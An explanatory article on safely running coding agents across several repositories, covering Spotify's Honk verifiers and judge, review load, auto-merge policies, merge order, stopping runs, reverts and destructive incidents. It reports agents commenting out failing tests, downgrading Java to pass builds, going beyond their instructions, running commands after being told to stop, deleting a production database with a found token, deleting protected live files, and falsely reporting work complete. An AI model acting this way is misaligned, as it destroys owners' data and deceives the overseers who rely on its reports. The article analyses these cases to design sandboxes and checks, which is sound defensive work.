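Spotify has close to 3,000 engineers, a backend repository of 40 million lines and thousands of smaller repositories, according to a talk by its chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson (*Coding is no longer the constraint*, sozai.app transcript). Spotify's Fleet Management system runs a small program on every software component that needs a change, then opens a pull request for each component.

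Spotify's scripts handled routine edits well, but harder edits needed more and more special cases. The script for updating Java dependencies grew to over 20,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), scripts could migrate 70 percent of the components in under a week, but the other 30 percent were extremely difficult. Spotify therefore replaced the script with an agent, now called Honk, that follows a written prompt. The surrounding system still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests and collects the reviews.

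Spotify worries about three outcomes. The agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance because someone can make the change by hand. It may open a pull request that fails CI, which leaves an engineer to decide whether half-broken code is worth fixing. The worst outcome is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong, because reviewers struggle to spot it among thousands of similar ones, and it can break the live service if they merge it.

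Honk usually makes the same kind of change in many repositories that don't depend on each other's pull requests. The rename needs four changes that work together, so it needs other checks in addition to Spotify's.

### Verifiers and a restricted container

A verifier is a fixed program that builds, formats or tests the agent's change and reports the result. Honk reaches all of them through one tool, called `verify`:

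1. The agent edits the code and calls `verify`.
2. The tool looks at the repository and chooses the verifiers that apply. For example, a file named `pom.xml` in the top directory means that the component uses the build system Maven, so the Maven verifier runs.
3. If a check fails, the tool returns only the relevant error messages. If everything passes, it returns a very short confirmation.
4. When the agent tries to finish, all the relevant verifiers run again. If one fails, no pull request opens and the user gets an error message.

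The agent does not see which verifiers exist or how they work, so it doesn't have to work out thousands of build configurations or read long logs that would fill its context. Because of the final check in step 4, it also cannot skip testing and report that it is done.

An agent can weaken the tests that check its changes, because the verifiers run whatever tests the edited repository contains. InfoQ reports that early agents commented out failing tests or downgraded the Java version to get a build through. Protecting files would block some of these edits, but ordinary test files have to stay editable because a rename may need to change them too.

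Spotify runs its coding agent in a container with limited permissions, few programs and almost no access to other systems. The agent can use only approved shell commands, and its Git tool has no push command. Separate infrastructure pushes the code and handles communication with users on Slack. A hijacked session could therefore do little more than put bad code in its own pull request, a much smaller blast radius than an agent with a developer's token would have.

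The first verifiers ran only on Linux, so they couldn't build Spotify's iPhone app. By March 2026 the company had moved verification to its CI system. Honk's branch now goes to GitHub, a service starts the CI builds, and a pull request opens only after they pass. This tests the change in a more realistic environment, but the builds run unreviewed code, so a company that copies the design should keep valuable secrets out of them.

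### A model that checks the change against the request

Some of Spotify's agents exceeded their instructions by refactoring code outside the task or disabling flaky tests. Such changes can pass every verifier, so Spotify added a language model as a judge after the verifiers. The judge received the original prompt and the diff, and decided whether the change followed the prompt.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in about half of those cases, so roughly one session in eight ended with the change still vetoed. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so nobody knew how many vetoes were mistaken or how many bad changes got through.

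By March 2026 Spotify had removed the judge because it was too rigid and vetoed valid changes. The speakers at QCon said models had improved and verification steps in the prompt were now enough. But techtrenches.dev's *Honk Is Not Magic* points out that Spotify has published no defect or revert rates, so outsiders can't check whether this is true.

A judge that compares the diff with the prompt would also have missed the worst mistake in the rename. If the prompt is "rename every `customer_id`", an agent that renames the payment company's number has followed it exactly. The judge can detect where the agent strayed from the prompt, but not a mistake in the prompt itself.

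### A migration that the agent couldn't test

A later migration at Spotify resembled the rename more closely. The company wanted to retire two user datasets that around 1,800 data pipelines read directly. It had six months to move those pipelines to new versions of the datasets, which meant changing the fields the pipelines used.

The pipelines used three frameworks. In one, Scio, teams' code varied so much that a single prompt became unmanageable, and the engineers gave up on the agent there. The other two were more uniform, but their repositories rarely had tests that ran at build time, so the agent couldn't check its own work. The teams that owned the pipelines had to test each change by hand before merging it.

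The engineers spent most of their effort on the instructions. They first asked Claude to adapt a migration guide written for people, but the guide left gaps, and the agent often guessed wrongly which old field matched which new one. The agent did much better once they gave it tables listing every match. Where a field needed a human decision, they told the agent to leave it alone and add a comment linking to the guide.

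Spotify sent out 240 automated pull requests and says they saved about ten engineering weeks, the same as its estimate for doing the entire migration manually. That saving looks too high, since the agent didn't handle the Scio pipelines and the owners still had to test the rest.

A similar table with only two rows would help the rename more than another verifier would. One row would change `customer_id` to `account_id` in customer records, and the other would leave `customer_id` unchanged in messages from the payment company. Somebody in billing could check both rows in a minute.

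### Why four passing test suites are not enough

The library, checkout, billing and reports could all pass their own tests after the rename even if billing and checkout were never tested against the changed library. Billing's tests may still have used the old published version. Checkout's may have used a mock, a small imitation of the library that returns made-up customer records, and the agent may have renamed the field in the mock too.

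Success in one repository can be misleading when a change spans several. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of agent program and model on 120 real tasks, each of which required changes in at least two repositories. The best combination got at least one repository right in 83 percent of the tasks, but solved only 42.5 percent completely. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all the tests for the new behaviour while another did not. *WideSWE* used tests that the agents couldn't see. A company doing new work has no such tests, so it may not find out that the second repository is broken until customers report it.

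One failure involved two repositories at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software. One program had to send structured information about an error to the other. The agent made both programs exchange a plain text name instead, then wrote tests that also used plain text. All the local tests passed because they used the same wrong format as the sender and receiver.

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with newer models on a second benchmark. The best of the five models tested solved 58.5 percent of 171 tasks, and inconsistency between repositories was the most common cause of failure, at 44.2 percent.

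Splitting the work into separate runs doesn't clearly help. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 89 tasks, using their best combination. One run across all the repositories solved 36 tasks, while a separate run for each repository solved 32. The methods gave different results on 20 tasks, so a gap of four could easily be due to chance. The separate runs also made about three times as many model requests.

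In more than a third of the best combination's failures, the agent did not recognise that some repository needed a change. Tests of the edited repositories may not reveal this kind of omission. For a field rename, a script can search every repository in the company for `customer_id` and list the matches, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require giving the agent access to all of them.

### Contract tests

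A contract test checks one side of an interface against a written example that both sides share. In Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, the advice for parallel work is to settle the interface first and let each agent build against the same contract test. For the rename, the example could be a short file in the library's repository:

```json
{
  "call": "get_customer(42)",
  "returns": {"account_id": 42, "name": "Ada Lopez"}
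}
```

The library's test calls `get_customer` and checks that the returned record has these fields. The tests for checkout, billing and reports load the same file instead of using their own made-up records. The reports test fails if reports still reads `customer_id`, which isn't in the file, and the library's test fails if `get_customer` still returns the old name. The services have to fetch the file from the library's new branch because the copy on `main` still describes the old record.

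Contract tests suit separate teams because each repository can run its tests alone. They are quick, and a failure usually shows which side is wrong.

The agent shouldn't write the contract, though, because in the Sentry case it would probably have written "plain text" there too. A person should make the one-line change to the example before the run starts, and the file should then be protected so that the agent can read it but not edit it. Billing needs a second contract, based on a real response from the payment company, to catch the mistaken rename there.

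The main limit is that a contract covers only what somebody thought to put in it. The file above doesn't cover nonexistent customers or records already saved under the old name.

### A combined build of all four branches

A combined build tests the actual changes together. It needs no copies of the repositories on GitHub, only one CI job that does the following:

1. Fetch the agent's branch from each of the four repositories and record the exact commits.
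2. Build the library from its branch.
3. Build checkout, billing and reports against that library, not the published one.
4. Run each repository's tests, then start the services and follow one customer through them. A test customer buys something in checkout, billing charges a test card, and the sale appears in reports under the right account.
5. Post the result on all four pull requests.

If any of the branches gets a new commit, the result is out of date and the job has to run again.

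A combined build can miss a mistake that all the repositories share. The Sentry programs, for example, would have worked together well with their plain text. A contract written by a person can catch such a mistake, while a combined build is better at finding problems nobody foresaw. Using both takes little work for four repositories.

*CrossSWE*, by Chen and colleagues, extends the idea by putting all of a task's repositories into one environment and running the tests on every mix of changed and unchanged versions. With *N* repositories there are 2ᴺ mixes, so the four-repository rename has 16. If each service always uses the library version in the mix, only the all-old and all-new mixes work. Every other mix has at least one service that can't find its field in the library. The rename, as the agent wrote it, therefore has no safe merge order, and the team should find that out before it merges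 the first pull request.

Testing every mix of changed and unchanged repositories takes a manageable 16 builds for four repositories, but 1,024 for ten. A team with ten could instead test just the mixes that will occur as it merges the changes in its planned order.

The job runs the agent's code with access to all four repositories, so it needs a read-only token, test credentials and restricted network access.

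Teams that use GitHub Agentic Workflows also have to make sure that the tests run, because CI doesn't start by default on pull requests the system creates. According to GitHub's *Triggering CI*, the same is true of commits the system adds to existing pull requests. A reviewer who sees no failed checks on billing's pull request may assume that its tests passed when none ran. The simplest way to run the combined build is to start it by hand once all four pull requests exist.

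### Reviewers have limited time

Tests don't show whether the company wanted a change, so people still have to read some of the code, and agents have greatly increased how much there is to review. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). That increase overstates the extra work for reviewers, because an agent may commit after nearly every action. Merged pull requests, a better measure, nearly quadrupled.

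Figures from individual companies are less dramatic but easier to interpret. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each developer produced 51 percent more changes than a year before, and that the changes contained about twice as much significant code. Together, these increases amount to roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a 76 percent increase in pull requests, and Gustavsson said in his talk that one of developers' most frequent complaints was having too many to review.

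Agent-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

### How well people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review by a person or a program. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, probably draws on this finding when it says that 61 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

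Much of the high rate of unreviewed agent pull requests seems to reflect which repositories were in the sample. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9 percent of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5 percent of the people's. The counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's.

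In those repositories, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2 percent on people's pull requests. Reviewers can write such instructions whether or not they have read the change carefully.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests in its sample without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, which was the usual rate for people's pull requests. However, for 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer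 counts as an independent reviewer.

More reviews don't necessarily mean better ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines, though the size of the pull requests did not change. The approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

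Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which fits better with overloaded reviewers approving out of habit. Experienced reviewers may instead have learned to give agents clearer tasks and so received better code, but this would not explain the delay as well. Either way, companies should worry most about habitual approval during a migration with hundreds of similar pull requests.

### Spending review time where it matters

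Thoughtworks recommends having people make decisions that would be hard to undo, such as whether to go ahead with a plan that edits several repositories at once. Automation should deal with mechanical gaps, such as a missing test, before a reviewer sees the change.

For the rename, somebody checks the plan before the agent starts. The list of four repositories, the two-row table of fields and the contract all fit on one page. This check is probably the best use of ten minutes in the project, because a mistake found then doesn't reach any of the pull requests.

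Thoughtworks also wants every pull request to have a short summary in a fixed format, covering the change's purpose, the test for each requirement and the main risk. In the rename, each summary should link to the other three pull requests and the combined build. Someone should also read all four diffs together.

Some of Spotify's measures would save time but remove a second opinion. One would let the person running a migration approve its pull requests. That person knows the change well but also wrote the prompt, so they are the least likely to notice if the prompt is wrong.

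### Scripted changes and agent changes

Some companies now let certain changes merge without any human review. Spotify's figures on this are easy to misread, because most of them describe scripts:

| | Scripted changes | Changes by Honk |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 2.5 million merged pull requests over several years | More than 1,500 merged by late 2025; about 1,000 every 10 days by March 2026 |
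| Merging | The vast majority merged automatically | Spotify gives no separate figure for automatic merges |

Gustavsson said the system behind the 2.5 million merges "was all pre-AI", according to sozai.app's transcript. He also said that Spotify now automatically approves some pull requests it considers safe, but he didn't say how many. The speakers at QCon described automatically merging the agent system's documentation changes as a possibility. The 2.5 million merges are good evidence that automatic merging can work for scripts, but very little evidence about agents.

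A person can review a script just once, because a script that only raises a version number will do the same in the thousandth repository as in the first. An agent writes a new change each time and may do something different in a later repository. At Meta, changes from an approved fixed script need no individual AI review, but every change that a model writes has to pass the checks separately.

For a large rename, the agent could write a script instead of editing each repository, and people could review and test the script before it runs everywhere. The agent would then edit only the repositories where the script fails.

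### The case for merging automatically

The best evidence in favour comes from Meta, whose RADAR system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them by May 2026. A change from one of Meta's coding agents has to pass several checks:

- The instructions that produced it must have a good record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents and few reverts.
- It must not touch certain kinds of code, including open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law.
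- A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 20 percent of changes qualify, though instructions with a strong record get a limit of 50 percent.
- A language model reads the code and must find no sign of risk.

Each set of instructions also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. An approved change waits before it merges, so a person can still reject it.

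Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues also say that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. Their estimate that changes spent 35 percent less time waiting for and undergoing review is possible.

Smaller organisations have made similar choices. At Vercel, a web hosting company, an agent reviews and merges 58 percent of the pull requests in one large repository (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has built its own version of RADAR, GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*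 (2026). PyTorch planned to limit automatic approvals to maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files (PyTorch, 2026).

If reviewers approve routine changes by habit, their approval adds little safety. Removing those changes from the review queue would give reviewers more time for billing's payment code.

### The case against it

Meta's figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, and such changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes with the same risk score to human reviewers and the rest to RADAR. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal.

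AI reviewers on their own have a mixed record too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that, among 3,109 pull requests, 45.2 percent of those reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68.4 percent of those reviewed only by people. Part of the gap may come from people choosing to review the pull requests they care about, but the AI tools' comments were often poor. In 60 percent of the 98 closed pull requests the researchers examined, at most 30 percent of the AI feedback was useful.

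The most serious problem for changes across repositories is that a risk score usually covers only one change. Each pull request in the rename is short and looks like routine tidying. RADAR's language model classifies refactoring that doesn't alter behaviour as safe, and the mistaken edit in billing looks exactly like that. The danger comes from the payment company's system and the other three repositories, none of which appear in billing's diff.

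Meta's rules would prevent much of the rename from merging automatically. They would exclude the client library if it is open source, and billing if it falls under financial reporting law. PyTorch's rule would also require the developer who started the run to have approval rights in every repository, which is unlikely when four teams own them.

The remaining services are checkout and reports. Automatic merging could be reasonable for reports if a person has approved the plan, the contract tests pass and the combined build has tested the exact commits that will merge. This would save one reviewer a few minutes. In a migration of 300 similar services, the same policy could save weeks, but a mistake in the plan would also be repeated across all of them.

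## Merging in order, stopping a run and undoing it

The hosting service merges the rename's four pull requests one at a time, whether a person or a program approves them, so for a while the company has a mixture of old and new code. If a merge fails or somebody spots a mistake halfway through, people have to finish the change or undo it.

### Why four merges can't be one transaction

A database transaction applies several changes together or not at all. Git can do the same within one repository, where a single commit can change any number of files. But merging the rename updates the `main` branches of four repositories, and the other three can change while the server updates the first. The library's merge might succeed and billing's then fail because a colleague has just merged a conflicting edit.

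Between merges, the effect on the three services depends on how they get the library. If they build against the library's `main` branch, a merge that replaces the old name breaks all of them at their next build. If each service names a fixed published version, nothing changes for it until somebody publishes a new version and updates the service to use it. Fixed versions let each service switch later, but they don't protect data that the services share. If the new checkout saves a record with only `account_id`, the old reports service won't find `customer_id` in that record.

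Deployment can also happen well after merging. Billing may run its old code for hours after its pull request merges, so the team has to track which version is running as well as which one is on `main`.

Thoughtworks describes a similar accident in which an agent renames a discount field in a billing service, the local tests pass, and two other services that use the field break. An agent that updated all three repositories together would make the missing edits, but the three merges would still happen separately.

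### A safe order for the rename

The usual solution, often called expand and contract, takes five merges instead of four:

1. Add `account_id` to the library and keep `customer_id`. Every record the library returns has both fields with the same value, and when a service saves a record under either name, the library writes both. Merge this and publish it, for example as version 2.1.
2. Move checkout, billing and reports to version 2.1 and the new name, in any order. Deploy each one.
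3. Check that nothing uses the old name any more.
4. Remove `customer_id` from the library and publish version 3.0.

The library now has three possible forms and each service has two, which makes 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations. If every service uses the library version in the combination, ten of them work:

| Names the library provides | Combinations that work | Example of a broken state |
|---|---|---|
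| Only `customer_id` | 1 of 8, with all three services on the old name | Reports merges first and asks for a field that doesn't exist yet |
| Both | All 8 | None |
| Only `account_id` | 1 of 8, with all three services on the new name | The library drops the old name while reports still reads it |

The safe order passes through six of the ten working combinations and none of the broken ones, so the team can stop after any merge and leave the repositories as they are over a weekend.

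The third step, removing the old name, takes the most patience. A search of the company's repositories finds code that mentions the old name, and the library can log a warning whenever a program reads it. But if reports has a job that runs once a month, a week without warnings doesn't show that the old name is unused. Old records in the database and old messages in a queue also have to be converted or expire. If the library is open source, the company can't search other people's programs, so it should announce the removal and publish it under a new major version number.

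An agent told to "rename `customer_id`" will probably just replace the name, so the instructions have to spell out the order of the changes. The shared contract should list both names until the last step. It also makes sense to remove the old name in a second run, once there is evidence that nobody needs it. The first run can then prepare one pull request that adds the new name to the library and three that change the services, which fits a cap of four.

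The disadvantage is an extra merge and some weeks of duplicate fields. Temporary code is easy to forget, so somebody should open an issue to remove it, with an owner and a date, on the day the first change merges.

### Linking changes across repositories

Some tools can enforce a merge order. Zuul, an open-source system, tests changes and merges them only if they pass. According to Zuul's *Project Gating*, a developer adds a line to billing's pull request with `Depends-On:` and a link to the library's pull request. Zuul then tests billing with the library's change included and won't merge billing until the library has merged. If the library's tests fail, Zuul drops both changes from the queue.

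This works best when the repositories share a queue. If they don't, the library has to merge before billing can enter its own queue. Zuul ignores any approval that billing's owner gives before that merge, so the owner has to approve the change again afterwards. In a large rollout, these ignored approvals could leave many finished pull requests waiting for no visible reason.

A rename done in one step creates a circular dependency, because the library and the services each need the other's change. Zuul rejects circular dependencies by default. If a team allows them, Zuul reports success only once every change in the circle has passed. Even then, one merge may succeed and the next fail, and according to Zuul's *Queue*, somebody may have to revert the first change or force the rest through.

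Zuul's developers considered repairing such failures automatically but leaned towards leaving repairs to people. Their early design note *Circular Dependencies* explains that an automatic repair would have to push a revert or rewrite the branch, and that the network fault that interrupted the merge could interrupt the repair too. For their own project, the developers prefer to upgrade in steps, as in the five-merge rename.

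Gerrit, a code review system used for Android, groups changes by a shared label called a topic. With the right server setting, submitting one change submits the whole topic, and none can go in until all are ready. According to Gerrit's *cross repository changes*, the changes are guaranteed to go in together only if they are all in one repository. Across several repositories, a storage failure or two people submitting at once can leave the topic half merged, though the document describes this as very rare. The limitation dates back to at least 2015, when Saville, Blewitt and Beller, in *atomic commits*, discussed an early version that submitted each change in quick succession.

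Gerrit accepts any text as a topic, so if agents in two runs both choose `rename`, Gerrit would tie their unrelated changes together, and either could block the other. Gerrit recommends prefixing the topic with the author's username. For an agent, the run's identifier would be a better prefix, because one account may start many runs.

For repositories on GitHub, Aviator's ChangeSets check the approvals and tests on a group of pull requests before merging them. According to Aviator's set-up guide, a setting can automatically group pull requests whose branches share a name. Grouping pull requests makes it harder to merge half a change by accident, but GitHub still has to update each repository separately. GitLab's *Poly Repos* lists joint review, merging and reverting across projects as goals, and says that merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, cover only one project.

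For the rename in five merges, simple one-way links from the services to the library are enough.

### What a merge queue guarantees

Two pull requests in the same repository can each pass their tests and still fail together, so a merge queue tests the combination before merging either. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, GitHub creates a temporary branch that contains the latest `main`, any pull requests ahead in the queue and the new one. If the required checks pass on that branch, GitHub merges the change. If they fail, GitHub removes the new pull request from the queue and rebuilds the temporary branches for those behind it.

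A merge queue's guarantee covers only the required checks on one branch. Wikimedia needed a queue that worked across the many projects that make up Wikipedia's software, but found that GitHub's queues and GitLab's equivalent each worked within a single project. The client library's queue therefore doesn't test checkout. A team could make the combined build a required check in all four queues, but another repository's `main` may change between the build and the merge.

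Merge queues can also fail. On 23 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's merge queue silently undid earlier changes when the queue merged groups of pull requests by squashing (turning each pull request into a single commit). The fault lasted from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC, according to GitHub's status page. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still had all the commits, but the main branches had the wrong contents, and GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically.

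If the rename had merged that afternoon, all the pull requests could have shown as merged while one of the changes was missing from `main`. After each merge, a script should check that the expected code is in `main` before the next merge starts.

### Stopping a run

Suppose the library's addition has merged, the other three pull requests are open, and an engineer in billing notices that the agent has renamed the payment company's field. The agent is still working on CI failures in reports.

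Telling it to stop is the weakest option. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, recounts a case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team later put such behaviour down to a critical bug. The engineer should use controls outside the model, and each of these leaves something running:

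| Action | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's process | New edits and new requests | Workers it has already started, CI on pushed branches, and any write the server has received |
| Revoke its tokens | Further pushes and reads of private code | Edits on its own machine, and the use of any other keys it holds |
| Disable the schedule and cancel queued workers | New attempts | Workers that are already running |
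| Turn off automatic merging, leave the merge queue and close the pull requests | Merges | CI jobs, and the deployment of anything already merged |
| Pause deployments | The release of merged code | Programs that are already running the new version |

If the agent is doing harm, the engineer should revoke the tokens first, because this cuts off every worker that uses them. If the agent is only wasting effort, cancelling the process first avoids disrupting other automation that may rely on the same token. Giving each run its own token removes the need to choose, because revoking it affects only that run. With a GitHub App, revoking the current token isn't enough if the run can request another, so an administrator should suspend the app's access.

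In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent's pull requests exist only as entries in a file until its job ends, so cancelling before then leaves the repositories unchanged. Cancelling while the writing job is opening the pull requests could leave some open and others missing. Cancelling an orchestrator doesn't stop workers started with `dispatch-workflow`, because those are independent workflow runs, so somebody has to find and cancel each one. GitHub's Dependabot example puts each target repository in its own concurrency group, which keeps two workers from changing the same repository at once but doesn't stop workers in other repositories.

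Cursor's agents can resume when a reviewer comments on a pull request, so writing "please don't merge this" might start the agent again and undo the engineer's work. Cancelling the agent first and explaining afterwards is safer.

The vendor's control page may be unavailable when a team needs to stop an agent. GitHub (2026) reports that people could neither start nor view Copilot cloud agent sessions for 11 minutes on 6 May 2026. An agent can open many pull requests in that time. Teams should know in advance how to cut off an agent without that page, and should test the method on a harmless run.

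If a worker loses its connection, the scheduler may assume it has died and start a replacement while the first worker is still running and able to push. Jarmak recommends assigning a higher number each time ownership changes and having the server reject writes that carry an older number. GitHub doesn't check such numbers on a push, but a company can get much the same effect by revoking the first worker's token before starting the replacement.

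The team then has to find out what the run did. Jarmak describes an agent that resumed an interrupted task. The checklist was nearly finished and the folder had no unsaved changes, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the work complete, also without editing a file. Comparing each branch with its starting commit would have immediately shown that no files had changed.

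Restarting has the opposite risk of doing something twice, as when the crashed process's replacement opened a second pull request. In a local test that Jarmak reports, a worker crashed at the same point, after requesting an outside change but before recording the result. A simple restart sent the request again and reported success. Another version, which had recorded the intended request before sending it, stopped and left the request for somebody to check because its outcome was uncertain. For the rename, a restarted script should look for an existing pull request from the same run before it opens one.

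A short script and a list are enough to track changes across four repositories, but hundreds may justify a workflow engine, a service that records each step and resumes after a crash. Jarmak cites Netflix, where temporary faults caused about 4 percent of cloud-operations deployments to fail, even though the software already retried them. After the team moved the coordination into such an engine, the rate fell to 0.0001 percent. Netflix measured this itself and changed several things at once, and the deployments didn't involve agents, so other teams shouldn't expect the same figure.

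### Reverting across repositories

To undo a run, a team has to find every change it made. The script that starts the run should create one identifier, such as `run-4821`, and put it in every branch name, pull request title and commit message. GitHub recommends a similar identifier for workers that an orchestrator starts. The commit message is the most important place, because teams often delete branches after merging. The script should also record the merge commits and published package versions somewhere the agent can't edit.

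A revert is a new commit that applies the opposite of an earlier one. It leaves the history intact, and on a protected branch it needs a pull request and review like any other change. Small commits make reverts more precise. *How I Run Two AI Coding Agents on One Codebase* (Mopathi, 2026) recommends them so that a team can keep part of an agent's work and reject the rest. If the agent put the payment field in a separate commit, a team could revert only that commit in billing. Squash merging would prevent this because it combines the commits into one.

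Reverts should go in the reverse order of dependency. If all five merges have happened and the company wants the old name back everywhere, it should:

1. Revert the removal in the library, so that it provides both names again, and publish that version.
2. Revert checkout, billing and reports in any order, on the new library version, and deploy them.
3. Revert the addition of `account_id` once nothing uses it.

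Starting with the third step would break all three services, because they would ask the library for a name it no longer has.

The company will rarely need to go that far. While the library provides both names, billing alone can go back to the old name, and checkout and reports can stay on the new one. This is perhaps the best argument for the five-merge order, because a team that had merged everything at once would have to either revert four repositories or repair billing in a hurry.

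Gerrit gives each joint submission an identifier, which it can use to create reverts for all the changes in that submission under one topic. These include changes that were merged only because another change depended on them, so there may be more reverts than the person expected. The reverts then go through normal review, and some may merge while others don't, as can happen with the original changes.

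A revert can also break newer work. If a colleague has since added a report that reads `account_id`, reverting the agent's edits may cause no text conflict, but the report will fail once the old library is restored. The reverts therefore need to go through the same combined build as the original changes. An ordinary script can create the reverts with its own credentials, since the run's tokens should no longer work.

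### Effects that a revert can't undo

Reverting changes the code in a repository. It has no effect on anything that has already left it.

Published packages are the most likely problem in the rename. If version 3.0 of the library drops the old name too early, other programs may already have downloaded it by the time anyone notices. Deleting it from the package registry doesn't remove those copies and can break the builds of programs that require that exact version. The company should publish 3.0.1 with the old name restored alongside the new one and tell people to upgrade.

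Database changes are harder to reverse. If the agent's pull request also renames a column in the customer database, reverting the code doesn't rename it back, and the old code can't find its data. If the change deleted the old column, its contents exist only in a backup, and restoring the whole backup loses everything customers have entered since it was made. The same gradual order helps. The team adds the new column, copies the data, writes to both columns for a while and deletes the old one last, after making a backup and testing that it can be restored.

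If the agent commits a secret, such as billing's payment key, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the repository's history, in colleagues' clones and perhaps in CI logs. The company therefore has to cancel the key, issue a new one and look for signs that somebody has used the old one. Private code that has reached a public pull request can't be cancelled and reissued this way.

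A company can at best offset what its software has already done in the outside world. If the faulty billing service charges the wrong customers, the company has to refund them. Engineers call a step like this a compensating action, and it works best if someone plans it before the merge. The plan can include one line for each of the five merges, explaining how to undo it. If nobody can fill in the line for a merge, that merge should require a person's approval.

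### The deleted database

The best-known loss of 2026 was the deletion of a database in nine seconds, which Jarmak reports from a Reddit thread. It did not involve a merge. The data's owner and the company that hosted it have both published accounts, and the host's account contradicts the claim that the backups were unrecoverable.

Crane founded PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment and found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single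 request, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation.

When questioned afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the project had written rules against destructive commands, and these did not prevent the deletion.

Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

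Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway then recovered it, and Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

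The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token had far more access than managing domains required.

Before the incident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but its API deleted immediately. The API now has the same delay. This is a sensible limit for any destructive operation because it works even if the token's permissions are too broad and the agent is wrong.

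Jarmak's rule is that no credential an agent can obtain should allow it to delete, overwrite or replace backups, or shorten how long they are kept. The agent may still check when the last backup ran. The rule also covers credentials an agent reaches indirectly, such as the stored token the PocketOS agent found. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data, so the recovery doesn't prove that the separate disaster backups saved the company. But PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data itself and had to depend on Railway.

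Jarmak also recommends testing that the agent's ordinary account cannot delete a test backup and that the emergency account can restore one. A company that tests only the first could discover during an incident that nobody can restore a backup.

Reverting the rename requires the old commits, so the agent shouldn't be able to delete branches or rewrite history on `main`. If those rules fail, all four repositories can be restored from a daily copy kept in an account that neither the agent nor its developer can write to.

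### Other destructive incidents

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The copied environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. When the agent cleaned up the copy, its commands followed the junctions and deleted the live files, along with the data that Git needed to restore them. Ten other jobs in the same session had gone well.

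Two limits were missing. The agent's account could delete the originals, although the task only required reading them, and the repository had no remote copy. These details come from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

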